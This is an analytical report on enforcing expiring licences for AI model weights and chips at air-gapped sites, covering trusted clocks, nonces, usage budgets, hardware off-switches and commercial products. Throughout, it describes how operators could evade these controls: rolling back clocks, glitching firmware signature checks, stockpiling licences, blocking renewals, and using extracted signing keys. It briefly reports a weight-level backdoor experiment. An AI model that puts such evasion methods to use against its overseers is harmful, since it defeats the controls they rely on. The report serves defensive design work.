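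*Network Time Security* (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The program first sets up an encrypted connection to the time server and obtains keys, then uses them to authenticate each request and reply. Nasrullah and Anwar consider this sound because it fully protects the messages and doesn't require the clocks to agree already. But setting up the connection is difficult for a machine that has lost track of the date, because it normally has to check whether the server's certificate has expired.

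*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that gives secure, rough time to clients "without any idea of what time it is". The server signs the client's nonce together with the time. A client can query several servers in turn and build each nonce from the previous reply, so that contradictory replies prove that at least one server gave a wrong time. The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has approved the protocol as an experimental standard.

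Both protocols require messages to travel out of the site and back. Putting an NTS server inside the site doesn't help, since authentication then proves only that the time came from a machine that the operator can set to any date. A relay on the site's boundary would work, because it can delay or block messages but can't forge them, though the site would no longer be air-gapped. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that querying many outside servers doesn't protect against blocking by a device that sits on every route, as the relay would.

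A courier can replace the relay. If the courier carries the nonce out on a disk and brings back the signed time three days later, the program can determine the date to within three days.

### A clock in a sealed box

The vendor can also supply the site with a small tamper-resistant device containing a battery, a clock and a signing key. The program sends the device a nonce and gets back the signed time within a fraction of a second. It rejects any reply that takes longer than, say, one second by the processor's protected counter, so the operator can't pass off a delayed reading as a current one. Unlike that counter, the device's clock keeps running while the main machine is off, so it also shows how long the shutdown lasted.

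An operator who heats or cools the device to slow its crystal might add minutes, perhaps an hour, to the ordinary drift. The seal has to cover the crystal to block the laser attack that Nasrullah and Anwar mention, and the device should erase its signing key if someone opens it. Each device also needs its own signing key, because a thief who extracted a shared one could forge dates for every customer.

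A flat battery is the most likely fault. The device must not restart from its factory date when power returns, because the operator could then reset it by removing the battery. If the device erases its key when the power fails, the program receives no valid time and stops. The operator then has to wait for a replacement, so a site that depends on the model would want two clocks. If both work, the program can use the later reading.

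### Three ways to show that a message is fresh

The program must verify that a renewal is recent, and the vendor must verify that an attestation is recent. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), an IETF architecture, lists three methods for verifying that an attestation is recent: synchronised clocks, nonces and epoch IDs.

With *synchronised clocks*, the sender adds a timestamp and the receiver compares it with its own clock. This takes only one message, but both sides need the right time. A vendor can check the timestamp on a renewal request from a site with a sealed clock, but a program without a trusted clock can't tell whether the timestamp on a renewal is current.

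With *nonces*, neither side needs to know the date, but one message has to go out and another has to come in.

*Epoch IDs* are markers that a third party sends to everyone at intervals. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) calls this third party the Epoch Bell. A system that receives a marker treats it as the start of a new epoch and doesn't need its own clock. If a site includes the latest marker in its attestation, the vendor can confirm that the attestation is no older than the marker. The latest version of the proposal, the IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), is still a draft.

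Epoch markers can be sent through a data diode to a site that allows no outgoing data, but the program there can't check whether the last marker it received is the last one sent. If an operator delays the markers and the lease renewals by the same three months, they remain consistent with each other. An epoch marker therefore gives the program only a lower bound on today's date, as any other signed date does.

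### Two-way renewal at a classified site

Suppose a classified installation lets files leave after a security officer has reviewed them. It could renew a 30-day lease by courier as follows.

1. On 1 June, the program generates a nonce, notes its counter reading s, and writes a request with the lease number, the nonce and a fresh attestation.
2. The security officer inspects the file and copies it to a new disk. A courier takes the disk to an office with a network connection, which forwards the file to the vendor.
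3. On 4 June, the vendor checks the attestation, decides whether the operator may continue, and signs a reply with the nonce, the date and the new term.
4. On 8 June, the reply reaches the site, and staff scan it for malware before they load it.
5. The program checks the signature and the nonce, and sets the end of the lease to s + 30 days, which is 1 July.

The round trip took seven days and the vendor signed on 4 June, so the program can also calculate that the date is between 4 and 11 June. The old lease has to last until the reply arrives, and the travel time uses up part of the new one.

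The officer in step 2 can't tell by inspecting the file whether the 16 or 32 bytes labelled "nonce" are an encrypted fragment of a classified document, because a nonce and well-encrypted data both look random. The signatures and hashes in the attestation pose the same problem, and they take up more space, so they could hide more.

While the program keeps running, the vendor may accept its original attestation, so the site can shorten each renewal request to the lease number and the nonce. A 16-byte nonce is 32 hexadecimal characters, which the officer can copy onto paper or read out over the telephone. The nonce can carry at most 16 bytes of hidden data out of the site per renewal. The vendor gives up little security, because only the running copy that generated the nonce will accept the reply. After a restart, the program needs the weight key again, and the site has to send the full attestation.

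### When nothing may leave the site

If the site forbids all outgoing data, the vendor has to prepare every renewal without a request.

1. Before the machine enters the secure area, the program attests itself to the vendor and receives the weight key. It can't repeat this after a later restart, so it has to seal the key on disk, together with a lease record that a monotonic counter protects.
2. Each month, the vendor signs a renewal that names the machine and contains a serial number, the current date and a term of 30 days.
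3. A courier or a data diode brings the renewal in.
4. The program checks the signature, the machine's name and the serial number, and raises the monotonic counter before it starts the new term.
5. The program runs for up to 30 days by its protected counter, then stops unless it has the next renewal.

To withdraw permission, the vendor stops preparing renewals. It never learns whether earlier ones arrived or whether the machine is running. If the operator leaves the machine off from June to August, three unused renewals accumulate and allow 90 days of running from September onwards, even if the vendor withdrew permission on 1 September. Marking the first renewal "valid until 30 June" doesn't prevent this, because the program has no evidence that June is over. A vendor that delivers twelve renewals at once to save on couriers loses the ability to revoke up to 360 days of running.

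A sealed clock closes this gap without sending anything out of the building, because the nonce and the reply travel only between the program and the clock. The June renewal then lapses on 30 June whether or not the operator has used it. If the vendor withdraws an operator's permission on 1 September, the operator can run the model only until its last renewal expires.

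## Can a lease count computation instead of days?

A licence needs a trustworthy clock only if it expires after a set time. A vendor can instead license a fixed amount of work, known as a *usage budget*. The program starts with the amount in the signed licence, subtracts the work it does and stops at zero. An operator who sets the date back, slows the TPM's clock or leaves the machine off for a year gets no extra work from the model. SecureLease did something similar for ordinary software by counting how often a customer used a protected function.

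The detailed designs come from proposals to control AI chips, not models. Governments restrict exports of powerful chips, but a smuggler can still move one to a banned country after the sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) therefore sketched a security module that blocks a chip without an up-to-date licence. Researchers at RAND proposed *offline licensing*, in which the licence covers an amount of computation. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a review that grew out of a workshop, such a scheme needs a licence, a meter that counts use, and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip when it has no valid licence.

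### A licence for 10^15 clock cycles

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie proposes a licensing design meant to let a chip maker add it with a firmware update, including to chips it has already sold. A regulator issues each licence as a small signed file that contains a licence number, the identity of the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits.

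When the chip starts, it first checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. It then does the following.

1. It looks in its non-volatile memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any licence the chip has already used, and contain a plausible allowance, for example not a negative one. Its signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
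2. If the chip finds no such licence, it reports an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and then adds the licensed cycles to its allowance.
4. While it works, it subtracts the cycles that pass.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts and goes back to step 1. An owner who has stored several licences can therefore keep working.

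In step 3, the chip must record the licence number before it adds the cycles. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power between the two operations and use the same licence again after the restart.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. He gives no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

If the owner ran the chip at 1.2 GHz, the licence would last 9.6 days, but the chip would do correspondingly less computation each day. As long as the meter counts the same signal that drives the arithmetic, slowing the count also slows the computation.

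An attacker might still tamper with the wires that carry the meter's readings. Petrie suggests taking readings from several hardware clocks, since AI chips probably have more than one, and checking that they agree. Deterring attackers requires a penalty for a mismatch, such as losing the rest of the current licence, but an honest owner with a faulty chip would face the same penalty.

### When the fuses run out

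The chip has to keep the numbers of used licences in memory that its owner can't restore to an earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite from outside. Petrie prefers the chip's *eFuses*, tiny links that the chip can burn but never repair. Chips already use them to reject outdated firmware.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the simplest way to count with fuses, which is to burn one for each licence. Binary counting would need fewer fuses, but going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means turning two ones back into zeros, and a burnt fuse can't be reset.

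Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or perhaps hundreds of unused fuse bits. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each licence has to last about 18 days. With only 20 bits, it has to last three months. A regulator therefore can't issue daily licences for such a chip, and the chip may run for weeks after the regulator decides to stop it.

Restarts make the shortage worse. The remaining allowance disappears when the power goes off, and the next start uses up a new licence and burns another fuse. With 18-day licences, the owner loses nine days of use on average when the power is cut at a random moment. A chip that restarts every week would use 100 fuses in less than two years.

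For new hardware, O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a small capacitor that could store enough energy to copy the count into flash memory as the power fails. Hourly backups would limit the loss if that copy failed. The flash memory would need physical protection, because an owner who could restore an old copy would get the used cycles back. Losing the remainder at power-off does help the regulator, though, because the owner can't open a licence, use a little of it and save the rest for next year.

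For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie proposes nonces. At every start the chip generates a request containing random data, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the signed reply permits a set number of operations. This needs no fuses, but an air-gapped site has to send a courier after every restart. Licences issued in advance are easier for such a site, which only has to tell the regulator its chips' identity numbers, and Petrie thinks it could do this by email.

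### Saving licences for later

Licences issued in advance remain valid until the chip uses them, so an owner can build up a stock. Suppose the regulator issues one 6.8-day licence every week, and the owner runs the chip only every other week. After a year the owner has used 26 licences and still has 26. If the regulator then stops issuing licences, the chip can run without a break for another 177 days.

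Under Petrie's remedy, the owner must show that the chip has used its earlier licences to get more. The chip signs an attestation that includes its record of used licences. The regulator doesn't have to worry about replayed reports. The highest used licence number only goes up, so an old report would make the owner look less entitled to a new licence.

If each licence allows an amount B, and the regulator permits at most k unopened licences besides the one in use, the owner can do no more than

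(k + 1) × B

after the regulator stops. With one spare licence of 6.8 days, that is less than two weeks at full speed. Setting k to zero would halve it, but the chip would then stand idle while the next licence was on its way.

The attestation has to leave the site, which some air-gapped sites won't allow. O'Gara and colleagues mention another defence against stockpiling, which is to put a real-time clock in the chip so that a licence can't be activated after a date written into it. That would work, but it requires the trustworthy clock that the budget was meant to replace.

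### Thousands of meters on one chip

A firmware licence can be bypassed if the chip accepts unauthorised firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common way to make this happen. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip verifies the signature, which can cause an unprotected chip to accept it. Petrie (2024) accepts this risk in an earlier design, arguing that the attack would be difficult to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

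His 2025 proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with the thousands of independent circuit blocks mentioned earlier. Each block has its own random-number generator, its own circuit for verifying signatures and its own allowance, which is zero when the power comes on. The block sends a nonce and receives a licence that is valid only for that nonce. It then adds the licensed amount to its allowance, subtracts one for each operation it lets through, and blocks its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

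Fooling one block with a voltage trick achieves very little, because the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to steal from the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

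The drawback is that the nonces add up to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, roughly 600 times as much as a single 16-byte nonce, which a security officer can copy onto paper. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres.

One variant of the block builds each nonce from the block's identity and a licence counter instead of random numbers. The counter needs about 2,000 one-time bits for five years of daily licences, which a designer can include in a new chip. An authoriser could presumably predict these nonces and prepare licences without hearing from the site, but the owner could then stockpile licences again.

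### What exists so far

No working AI chip uses any of these licensing schemes, as far as the published reviews show. O'Gara and colleagues call research on hardware-based AI licensing "nascent". The closest commercial precedent they name is Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed both on-chip metering and embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", its category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes.

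Firmware would be quicker than new circuits. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. Petrie and Aarne expect hardware built into the chip to take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips replace the old ones in the most advanced AI development.

Two projects from 2026 have built parts of the mechanism such a lease would need. In a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) wrote and tested circuit-level code for an off-switch on two GPU designs. The switch authenticates each command, rejects repeats, and takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area. But it acts on a signal from an outside monitor, not on a used-up budget, so an operator who blocked the signal could keep the chip running.

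*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) got closer to a countdown with a gate on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The gate sits between the processor and a matrix-multiplication accelerator. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its complete list of settings together with a rising sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, marks the approval as used and only then starts the accelerator. In a test with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that had been altered or sent twice. It added about ten microseconds to each start.

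El-Hadedy's gate needs a separate approval for each job, though, and one pass through the test model takes 210 jobs. If each pass produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, a 500-token answer needs 105,000 approvals. A usage budget would cover them all with one signature. A reset also clears the gate's key and its memory of used approvals, so the design assumes that untrusted software can't trigger a reset, but a vendor can't assume the same of an operator who can cut the power.

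Chip makers may not want to build any of this. NVIDIA has called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

### A budget for one model

A model vendor can use the countdown without changing the chip or getting help from the chip maker, as long as the chip already has a TEE. The budget then applies only to the vendor's program in the TEE, which checks the licence, counts its own work, and erases the weight key and the weights when the budget runs out. The operator can still use the chips for other work.

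Counting is also easier for the vendor's program than for a chip's meter. The meter has to measure whatever software the owner runs, so it needs protected counters in hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the performance counters in existing AI chips don't qualify, because users can control and reset them. The vendor's program is the only software that can read the weights, so it can keep its count in protected memory.

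To keep its count across restarts, the program could use a TPM's monotonic counter instead of fuses. Suppose the licence allows a billion tokens, and the program divides them into 1,000 blocks of a million. It raises the counter by one before starting each block. The operator then loses at most one block, or 0.1% of the budget, in a power cut, and 1,000 updates are far too few to wear the counter out.

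This also prevents an operator from getting more computation by running several copies of the program on one machine. If ten copies all have to raise the same counter before every block, they share one budget and use it up ten times as fast. The licence has to name the TPM, and the program has to use a nonce to check that the TPM raised the counter, but it no longer matters if the operator delays the reply.

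A model budget is weaker than a chip licence if someone breaks into the TEE and copies the weights. The vendor's countdown doesn't apply to the copy, but a chip that needs a licence would still need one to run it. Petrie suggests that later versions of his circuit blocks could accept licences for specific model weights, so that the chip itself would enforce the vendor's limit.

### Cycles, operations or tokens

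Petrie counts cycles because they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, and because every AI chip can count them. He only wanted to switch chips on or off, so he didn't need a finer measure. For a leased model, cycles are a poor measure of what the customer gets. A newer chip may do more in each cycle, so the same licence would allow more answers on better hardware. Depending on which clock the meter follows, an idle model may also use up its licensed cycles overnight.

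Counting arithmetic operations measures the work more closely. To generate a token, a model uses each of its weights roughly once, for one multiplication and one addition. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about two trillion operations per token, or fewer if it uses only some of its weights for each token.

But chips do more than one kind of operation. Their floating-point units do high-accuracy matrix multiplication and their integer units do a faster kind, according to a table by RAND researchers that O'Gara and colleagues reproduce. A chip licence that limited only floating-point operations would leave the integer units unrestricted. This is less of a problem for a leased model, because the vendor's program decides how to do the arithmetic.

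Tokens are the easiest unit to put in a contract. They don't depend on the hardware, the program can count them exactly, and the customer can check the count against its own records. But a lease that counts only generated tokens can miss most of the computation. To write a 200-token summary of a 100,000-token file, the model processes about 500 times as many tokens as it generates, so the vendor should count input tokens too.

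I would count both input and output tokens for a leased model, and leave cycles to the chip regulators. None of these units measures harm, though, since an answer that helps someone make a weapon uses no more of the budget than a routine letter of the same length.

### How long a budget can last

Suppose the vendor decides to withdraw permission when an amount b of the budget remains, and the operator uses u per day on average. If the vendor issues no more licences, the model stops after

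b / u

days. The operator chooses u, so this delay has no upper limit. With a lease of term T and grace period G, and a clock that works, the model stops after T + G at the latest.

The table shows how long a billion tokens would last, assuming a server that can produce 5,000 tokens a second.

| Use | Tokens per day | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Server at full speed | 432 million | 2.3 days |
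| Large department | 10 million | 100 days |
| Small team | 1 million | 2.7 years |
| Occasional questions | 100,000 | 27 years |

An operator who has just lost permission will probably ration the remaining computation for the tasks that matter most. If the program has to survive restarts without contacting the vendor, the sealed weight key also stays on the operator's disk until that computation is used up. That gives an attacker years to find a flaw in the TEE, on a machine that the vendor can no longer require anyone to update.

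This may not matter to a vendor that worries mainly about payment, since a customer who has paid for a billion tokens can use them whenever it likes. But a vendor that has discovered misuse wants the model to stop soon, and a budget alone can't ensure that.

The two limits work well together in a lease under which the model stops after 30 days or a billion tokens, whichever comes first. At full speed, the server in the table could produce about 13 billion tokens in 30 days, but the token budget limits it to one billion even if the operator freezes the clock. If the operator hardly uses the model, the lease still ends after 30 days, unless the operator has tampered with the clock.

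## What do today's products for protected AI models enforce?

A lease that ends after 30 days or a billion tokens needs a program that tracks time and token use and erases the weights at the end. By late 2026, vendors could buy or download most of what is needed before the lease ends, including weight encryption, attestation, and a key broker that rejects unapproved programs. A rule for when a running program must stop is harder to find. OPAQUE, which runs AI workloads inside TEEs, included one in its Weight Custody Manifest of September 2026. NVIDIA's description of its trust model and an announcement by Fortanix and Spectro Cloud explain who gets the key, but not when the program has to give it up.

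### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open standard for companies that give valuable models to customers who insist on running them on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, summarizes its aim in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

Siddique explains the mechanism in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them, including the fingerprints of approved programs. The model's builder and a *custodian*, who runs the key broker, both sign these conditions. The broker then releases the key through the attested sequence that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, with a challenge that works only once. It also checks whether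 the manifest or the evidence has been revoked.

The broker has to be told in advance which manifest applies. Otherwise a customer could write a looser one, sign it with its own keys and present it with the request. The signatures would be valid even though the wrong people had made them.

#### Renewal after the release

WCM treats the key's release as the start of a lease. The program must renew its permission within a configurable interval, which Siddique calls the "configured cadence". If a renewal doesn't arrive in time, the program must stop serving and wipe the key.

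This is the same default as in the renewal cycle described earlier. It also lets a builder withdraw access later, because the running model stops when its next renewal fails. Help Net Security mentions that builders can withdraw access but doesn't give the steps.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, the teams that deploy WCM have to connect it to "a suitable time source", which leaves the hardest part of the problem to them. The builder can still require a protected processor counter by approving only programs that read one.

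The deployment team is also responsible for erasure. Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python code doesn't prove that a production system has cleared its memory. His description of the rule covers only the key, so a builder would also have to make sure the program erases the readable weights.

Whether WCM suits an air-gapped site depends on where the broker runs. If the broker is outside the site, the configured interval has to allow time for a courier's trip. Running it inside makes renewals quick, but the builder still needs a way to stop them.

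#### What the tests cover

OPAQUE published WCM as a developer preview, with a software kit and 91 test cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The reference code passes all 91, though Siddique calls the run a self-test and not an independent certification. The tests check the code's logic against synthetic certificate roots, which stand in for the manufacturers' keys that real hardware signatures lead back to. They include no cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. This omission matters for a large model because its decrypted weights are in GPU memory while it runs.

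The public example runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key and no weights. Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the kit. The broker released the key for the approved fingerprint and refused it for a modified program's fingerprint, which wasn't on the accepted list. This confirms that the broker's rule works as written, but the test didn't use a TEE.

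OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. It says two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs would be stronger evidence than the 91 tests, but the company reported them itself, and they cover the release of the key. They don't show what a real GPU server does when a renewal fails.

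Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from intact hardware or from an attacker who has extracted the signing key, and that no test suite can remove this limit. Such an attacker could present evidence that passes verification from an unprotected machine, receive the weight key there and keep using it without renewing the lease. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to published research on physical attacks.

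### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's design is for running a vendor's proprietary model on a cluster that another party operates. The cluster uses Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over many machines and restarts them when they fail. NVIDIA divides the responsibilities as follows:

- The model provider supplies the serving program and the encrypted weights, and decides which fingerprints and conditions are acceptable.
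- The key-release authority keeps the policy and the reference values, checks the evidence and releases the weight key.
- The platform operator runs the machines, firmware, network and storage, without access to readable weights or keys.
- The enterprise that owns the data decides what goes into the model and what happens to the answers and logs.

The *Trust & Threat Model* page mentions no lease, renewal or clock, and describes nothing that would make a program give back the weight key. If the model provider withdraws its approval, this takes effect only when the program next starts, and the platform operator decides when to restart it.

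A vendor could add the missing rule to its own serving program without changing NVIDIA's design. The customer would have to agree to the renewal connection, because NVIDIA expects the parties to settle the allowed network paths beforehand.

NVIDIA expects most parties to a deployment to rely on signed files and measured builds rather than unrestricted review of each other's source code. A customer who could lose an important service on a certain date has good reason to ask for more. NVIDIA allows for source review, outside audits and reproducible builds in high-assurance deployments, particularly where the code handles regulated data.

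NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service among the threats that the design doesn't cover. This is a bigger problem for enforcing an end date than for keeping a model secret, because an administrator employed by the customer wouldn't have to steal anything. They could just keep approving new starts after the vendor wanted them to end.

### Fortanix and Spectro Cloud at disconnected sites

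Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* describes how Spectro Cloud's PaletteAI software sets up clusters while Fortanix supplies attestation and key management. One Fortanix product attests the processor, GPU, firmware and container image (the packaged program), and another releases the decryption key only to workloads that pass. Model vendors can therefore ship encrypted weights into a customer's data centre.

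For disconnected sites, the announcement promises that "key release stays inside the boundary". A key manager on the premises can check evidence and release keys without an outside connection. But the announcement doesn't cover who administers that key manager, how long a program may keep a released key, or which clock would measure the time. If the customer's own staff set the release policy, the vendor is relying on the contract to enforce the end date.

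The announcement also covers Agent Launchpad, an early preview from Spectro Cloud that counts tokens and sets quotas for each AI agent, team and workload. These quotas help the customer's platform team control its own spending, and the team can presumably raise them, so they can't replace a vendor's usage budget.

Closed models also run in customers' buildings on installations run by a cloud company, as Claude does at Akbank, where AWS runs the installation. Permission to use the model there could presumably be revoked over the connection that AWS uses to manage the machines. An air-gapped site has no such connection, and usually no technicians from a cloud company.

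### Licences without protected hardware

Many vendors of ordinary software must decide how long a customer may go without contacting them. Their licence terms are a useful comparison because they show what vendors accept when they mostly trust their customers.

Roboflow, which sells tools for building image-recognition systems, lets enterprise customers run models from files stored on their own machines. Roboflow's *Offline Mode*, as it stood in late November 2026, tells customers to download everything while connected and then test a restart with the network unplugged. It gives no time limit after which the stored models stop working. A machine that regains its connection stays in Offline Mode until someone changes the setting.

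In offline mode, the software can't check whether a customer's access key is still valid. If an administrator has switched on such checks for stored models, the software won't start offline until the administrator also sets `ALLOW_OFFLINE_MODEL_CACHE_AUTH_BYPASS`, which lets the customer waive the vendor's check. Roboflow reserves this option for trusted, single-tenant installations. The practical risk to an offline model is that the software can delete its files when the store reaches its size limit, and the machine needs a connection to download them again.

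Roboflow's software also has a fallback for customers who are normally online. If the company's server is unreachable or reports an internal fault, the program may use its stored copy of a workflow, which defines how several processing steps are linked. The fallback doesn't apply if the server replies that the customer lacks permission. This distinction is reasonable because an honest customer shouldn't suffer for a server fault, but a hostile operator could trigger the fallback by blocking the refusal. The fallback recovers only the workflow, so loading the model itself may still fail.

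GitLab, which makes a platform for writing and managing software, requires customers who need its AI features on a closed network to obtain an exemption from its usual cloud licensing before they buy. They also need an offline licence. GitLab's installation guide doesn't specify how long that licence lasts or what happens if it lapses.

But the licence covers GitLab's platform, not the AI model. In the guide's example, staff carry in Mistral Small, an open-weight model of about 48 gigabytes, and run it with vLLM, a separate open-source program. If the licence ended, the customer would still have the weights and a program that can run them.

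With GitLab, the customer's installation signs the tokens that let it use the gateway to the model, and each token is valid for at most an hour. This limits the damage from a stolen token. But the customer creates the signing key and can keep issuing new tokens indefinitely. The expiry time would restrict the customer only if someone else held that key.

#### Thales moves away from leases

Thales sells Sentinel, a licensing system that other software companies build into their products. According to Thales' *Decoupling of Lease Renewal and Entitlement Updates*, a lease used to last 90 days by default, and the software renewed it every 24 hours and at every start. A customer whose connection failed therefore had at least 89 days to repair it, and one who blocked the connection on purpose could keep using the product for about as long.

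Since versions 10.1 of Sentinel RMS and 5.5 of Sentinel EMS, the default has been a licence for the full duration of the contract, with no automatic renewal. The frequent renewals had mainly served to deliver changes to a customer's rights, such as an added or removed feature, but they left large numbers of activation records that took up storage and slowed the system. Now the customer's software checks for such changes every hour, separately from the lease. Thales advises vendors to use leases only if they have another reason to, such as billing that follows the lease period.

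The new arrangement is quicker when the customer cooperates, since a removed feature can disappear within hours of the change reaching the server. It is weaker against a customer who blocks the hourly query. Thales mentions no penalty for missed queries, so such a customer could presumably use the product until the contract ends. That may be reasonable for software whose buyers pay in advance, but a model vendor worried about misuse would want the old settings, which the vendor can still restore by clearing two check boxes.

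Thales also suggests renewing late in the term, for instance after 80% of it has passed. With a 90-day lease, that is day 72, which leaves the customer 18 days to fix the problem if renewal fails.

Restarts also no longer trigger a renewal, which saves some server traffic. A site that loses power keeps its licence, but the software has to read the licence back from disk. For a leased model, that would require protection against rollback.

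### The terms side by side

In the table, "not given" means the named page or announcement does not specify this. The entries for OPAQUE come from Siddique's account of the specification.

| Product or document | Once or leased | Term | Clock | When the term ends | Without a network | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAQUE's WCM | Leased | Configurable | Left to the deployment team | Program stops and wipes the key | Depends on where the broker runs | Specification, with tests on synthetic evidence |
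| NVIDIA, *Trust & Threat Model* | Released after attestation | Not given | Not given | Not given | Possible with keys on site | Reference design |
| Fortanix and Spectro Cloud | Released after attestation | Not given | Not given | Not given | Yes | Company announcement |
| Roboflow, Offline Mode | Stored files, no lease | Not given | Not given | Not given | Yes | Product documentation |
| GitLab, offline installation | Platform licence; open weights | Not given | Not given | Not given | Yes | Installation guide |
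| Thales Sentinel, old default | Leased | 90 days, renewed daily | Not given | Access ends unless renewed | Until the lease ends | Product documentation |
| Thales Sentinel, new default | One licence | Full contract | Not given | Access ends | Until the licence ends | Product documentation |

The clock column is nearly empty. This is unsurprising for ordinary software, because a customer who sets the date back to save a licence fee takes a legal risk for a modest gain. The operator of a model that the vendor won't release openly may have much more to gain, and the vendor can't tell when a 30-day term will end if the product doesn't state which clock it uses.

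### Open weights, with no lease at all

Many disconnected sites avoid the need for expiring keys by choosing a model whose weights anyone may download. For example, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 30 June 2026) reports that the data-analysis company Palantir uses NVIDIA's Nemotron open models to build customised versions for US government agencies. The agencies run these models on their own air-gapped systems, continue training them on their own data, and own the resulting models, including the weights.

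Palantir's software manages deployment, access to data and audit records around the model, and NVIDIA offers its AI Enterprise software as support. If either subscription ended, the agency would still have a working model. This is probably the strongest argument for open weights if a government worries that a supplier might cut it off. But choosing open weights means the agency can't use models that their owners keep closed.

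Open weights also shift security work to the customer. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that safeguards run by a model's provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once an organisation holds the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The customer can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and so could anyone who handled the file before it arrived. In one experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

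Testing a model's behaviour may miss such a change, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the publisher's cryptographic signature first. For an air-gapped site, this check is easiest before the files enter the isolated network. GitLab notes that the usual tools for copying container images don't copy the signatures. It tells customers who use its FIPS image, a version for sites that must meet US government cryptography standards, to verify the image on the connected machine.

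## How long must a lease be at an air-gapped site, and how much does that delay revocation?

Today's products for protected AI models leave the length of the lease open. At an air-gapped site, the vendor and the operator can work out the shortest workable lease from four lengths of time:

- R is the interval between two scheduled courier trips.
- L is the turnaround of one renewal, from the program's request until it accepts the reply. It includes travel both ways, the vendor's decision and the site's approval of the incoming disk.
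- M is the extra wait if a delivery fails.
- E is a margin for emergencies in which nobody can enter or leave.

The lease term T and the grace period G together have to cover all four:

T + G ≥ R + L + M + E.

Suppose a courier visits a classified site every 90 days. The request takes three days to reach an office with a network connection, the vendor needs a day to decide, the reply takes three days to come back, and the site's security staff need a week to approve the disk. The turnaround is then 14 days. If a disk gets lost, the site waits 90 days for the next courier. With 16 days for emergencies, the sum is

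90 + 14 + 90 + 16 = 210 days,

which the vendor could split into a lease of 180 days and a grace period of 30.

The program sends a request on day 0, and its lease runs from that day. It sends a second request on day 90, but the reply gets lost. It sends a third on day 180 and accepts the reply on day 194, 16 days before it would have stopped.

The week allowed for approving the disk is an assumption, and real sites will differ. A renewal is a tiny file and should be approved quickly, but new software takes longer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) test each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use. A site may want to test a new version of the vendor's loading program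 just as carefully. So if the vendor stops accepting an old version because of a flaw, it has to send the replacement well before the next renewal depends on it.

### What 210 days means for revocation

With T = 180, R = 90 and G = 30, the formulas for connected sites give a longest revocation delay of T + G = 210 days and an average of T − R/2 + G = 165 days. The model keeps running through any outage of up to T − R + G = 120 days.

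Those formulas leave out message travel time. With a 14-day turnaround, the reply to a request sent after day 196 arrives too late, so only 106 of the 120 days are usable. The vendor signs the reply on day 4, when four days of the new lease have already passed, so the real revocation delays are four days shorter than the formulas give.

Courier trips account for 180 of the 210 days, so changing the courier arrangements makes the biggest difference.

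| Site | R | L | M | E | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier every 90 days; after a failure, the site waits for the next one | 90 | 14 | 90 | 16 | 210 days | 165 days |
| Courier every 90 days; after a failure, a special courier leaves at once | 90 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 134 days | 89 days |
| Courier every 30 days | 30 | 14 | 30 | 16 | 90 days | 75 days |
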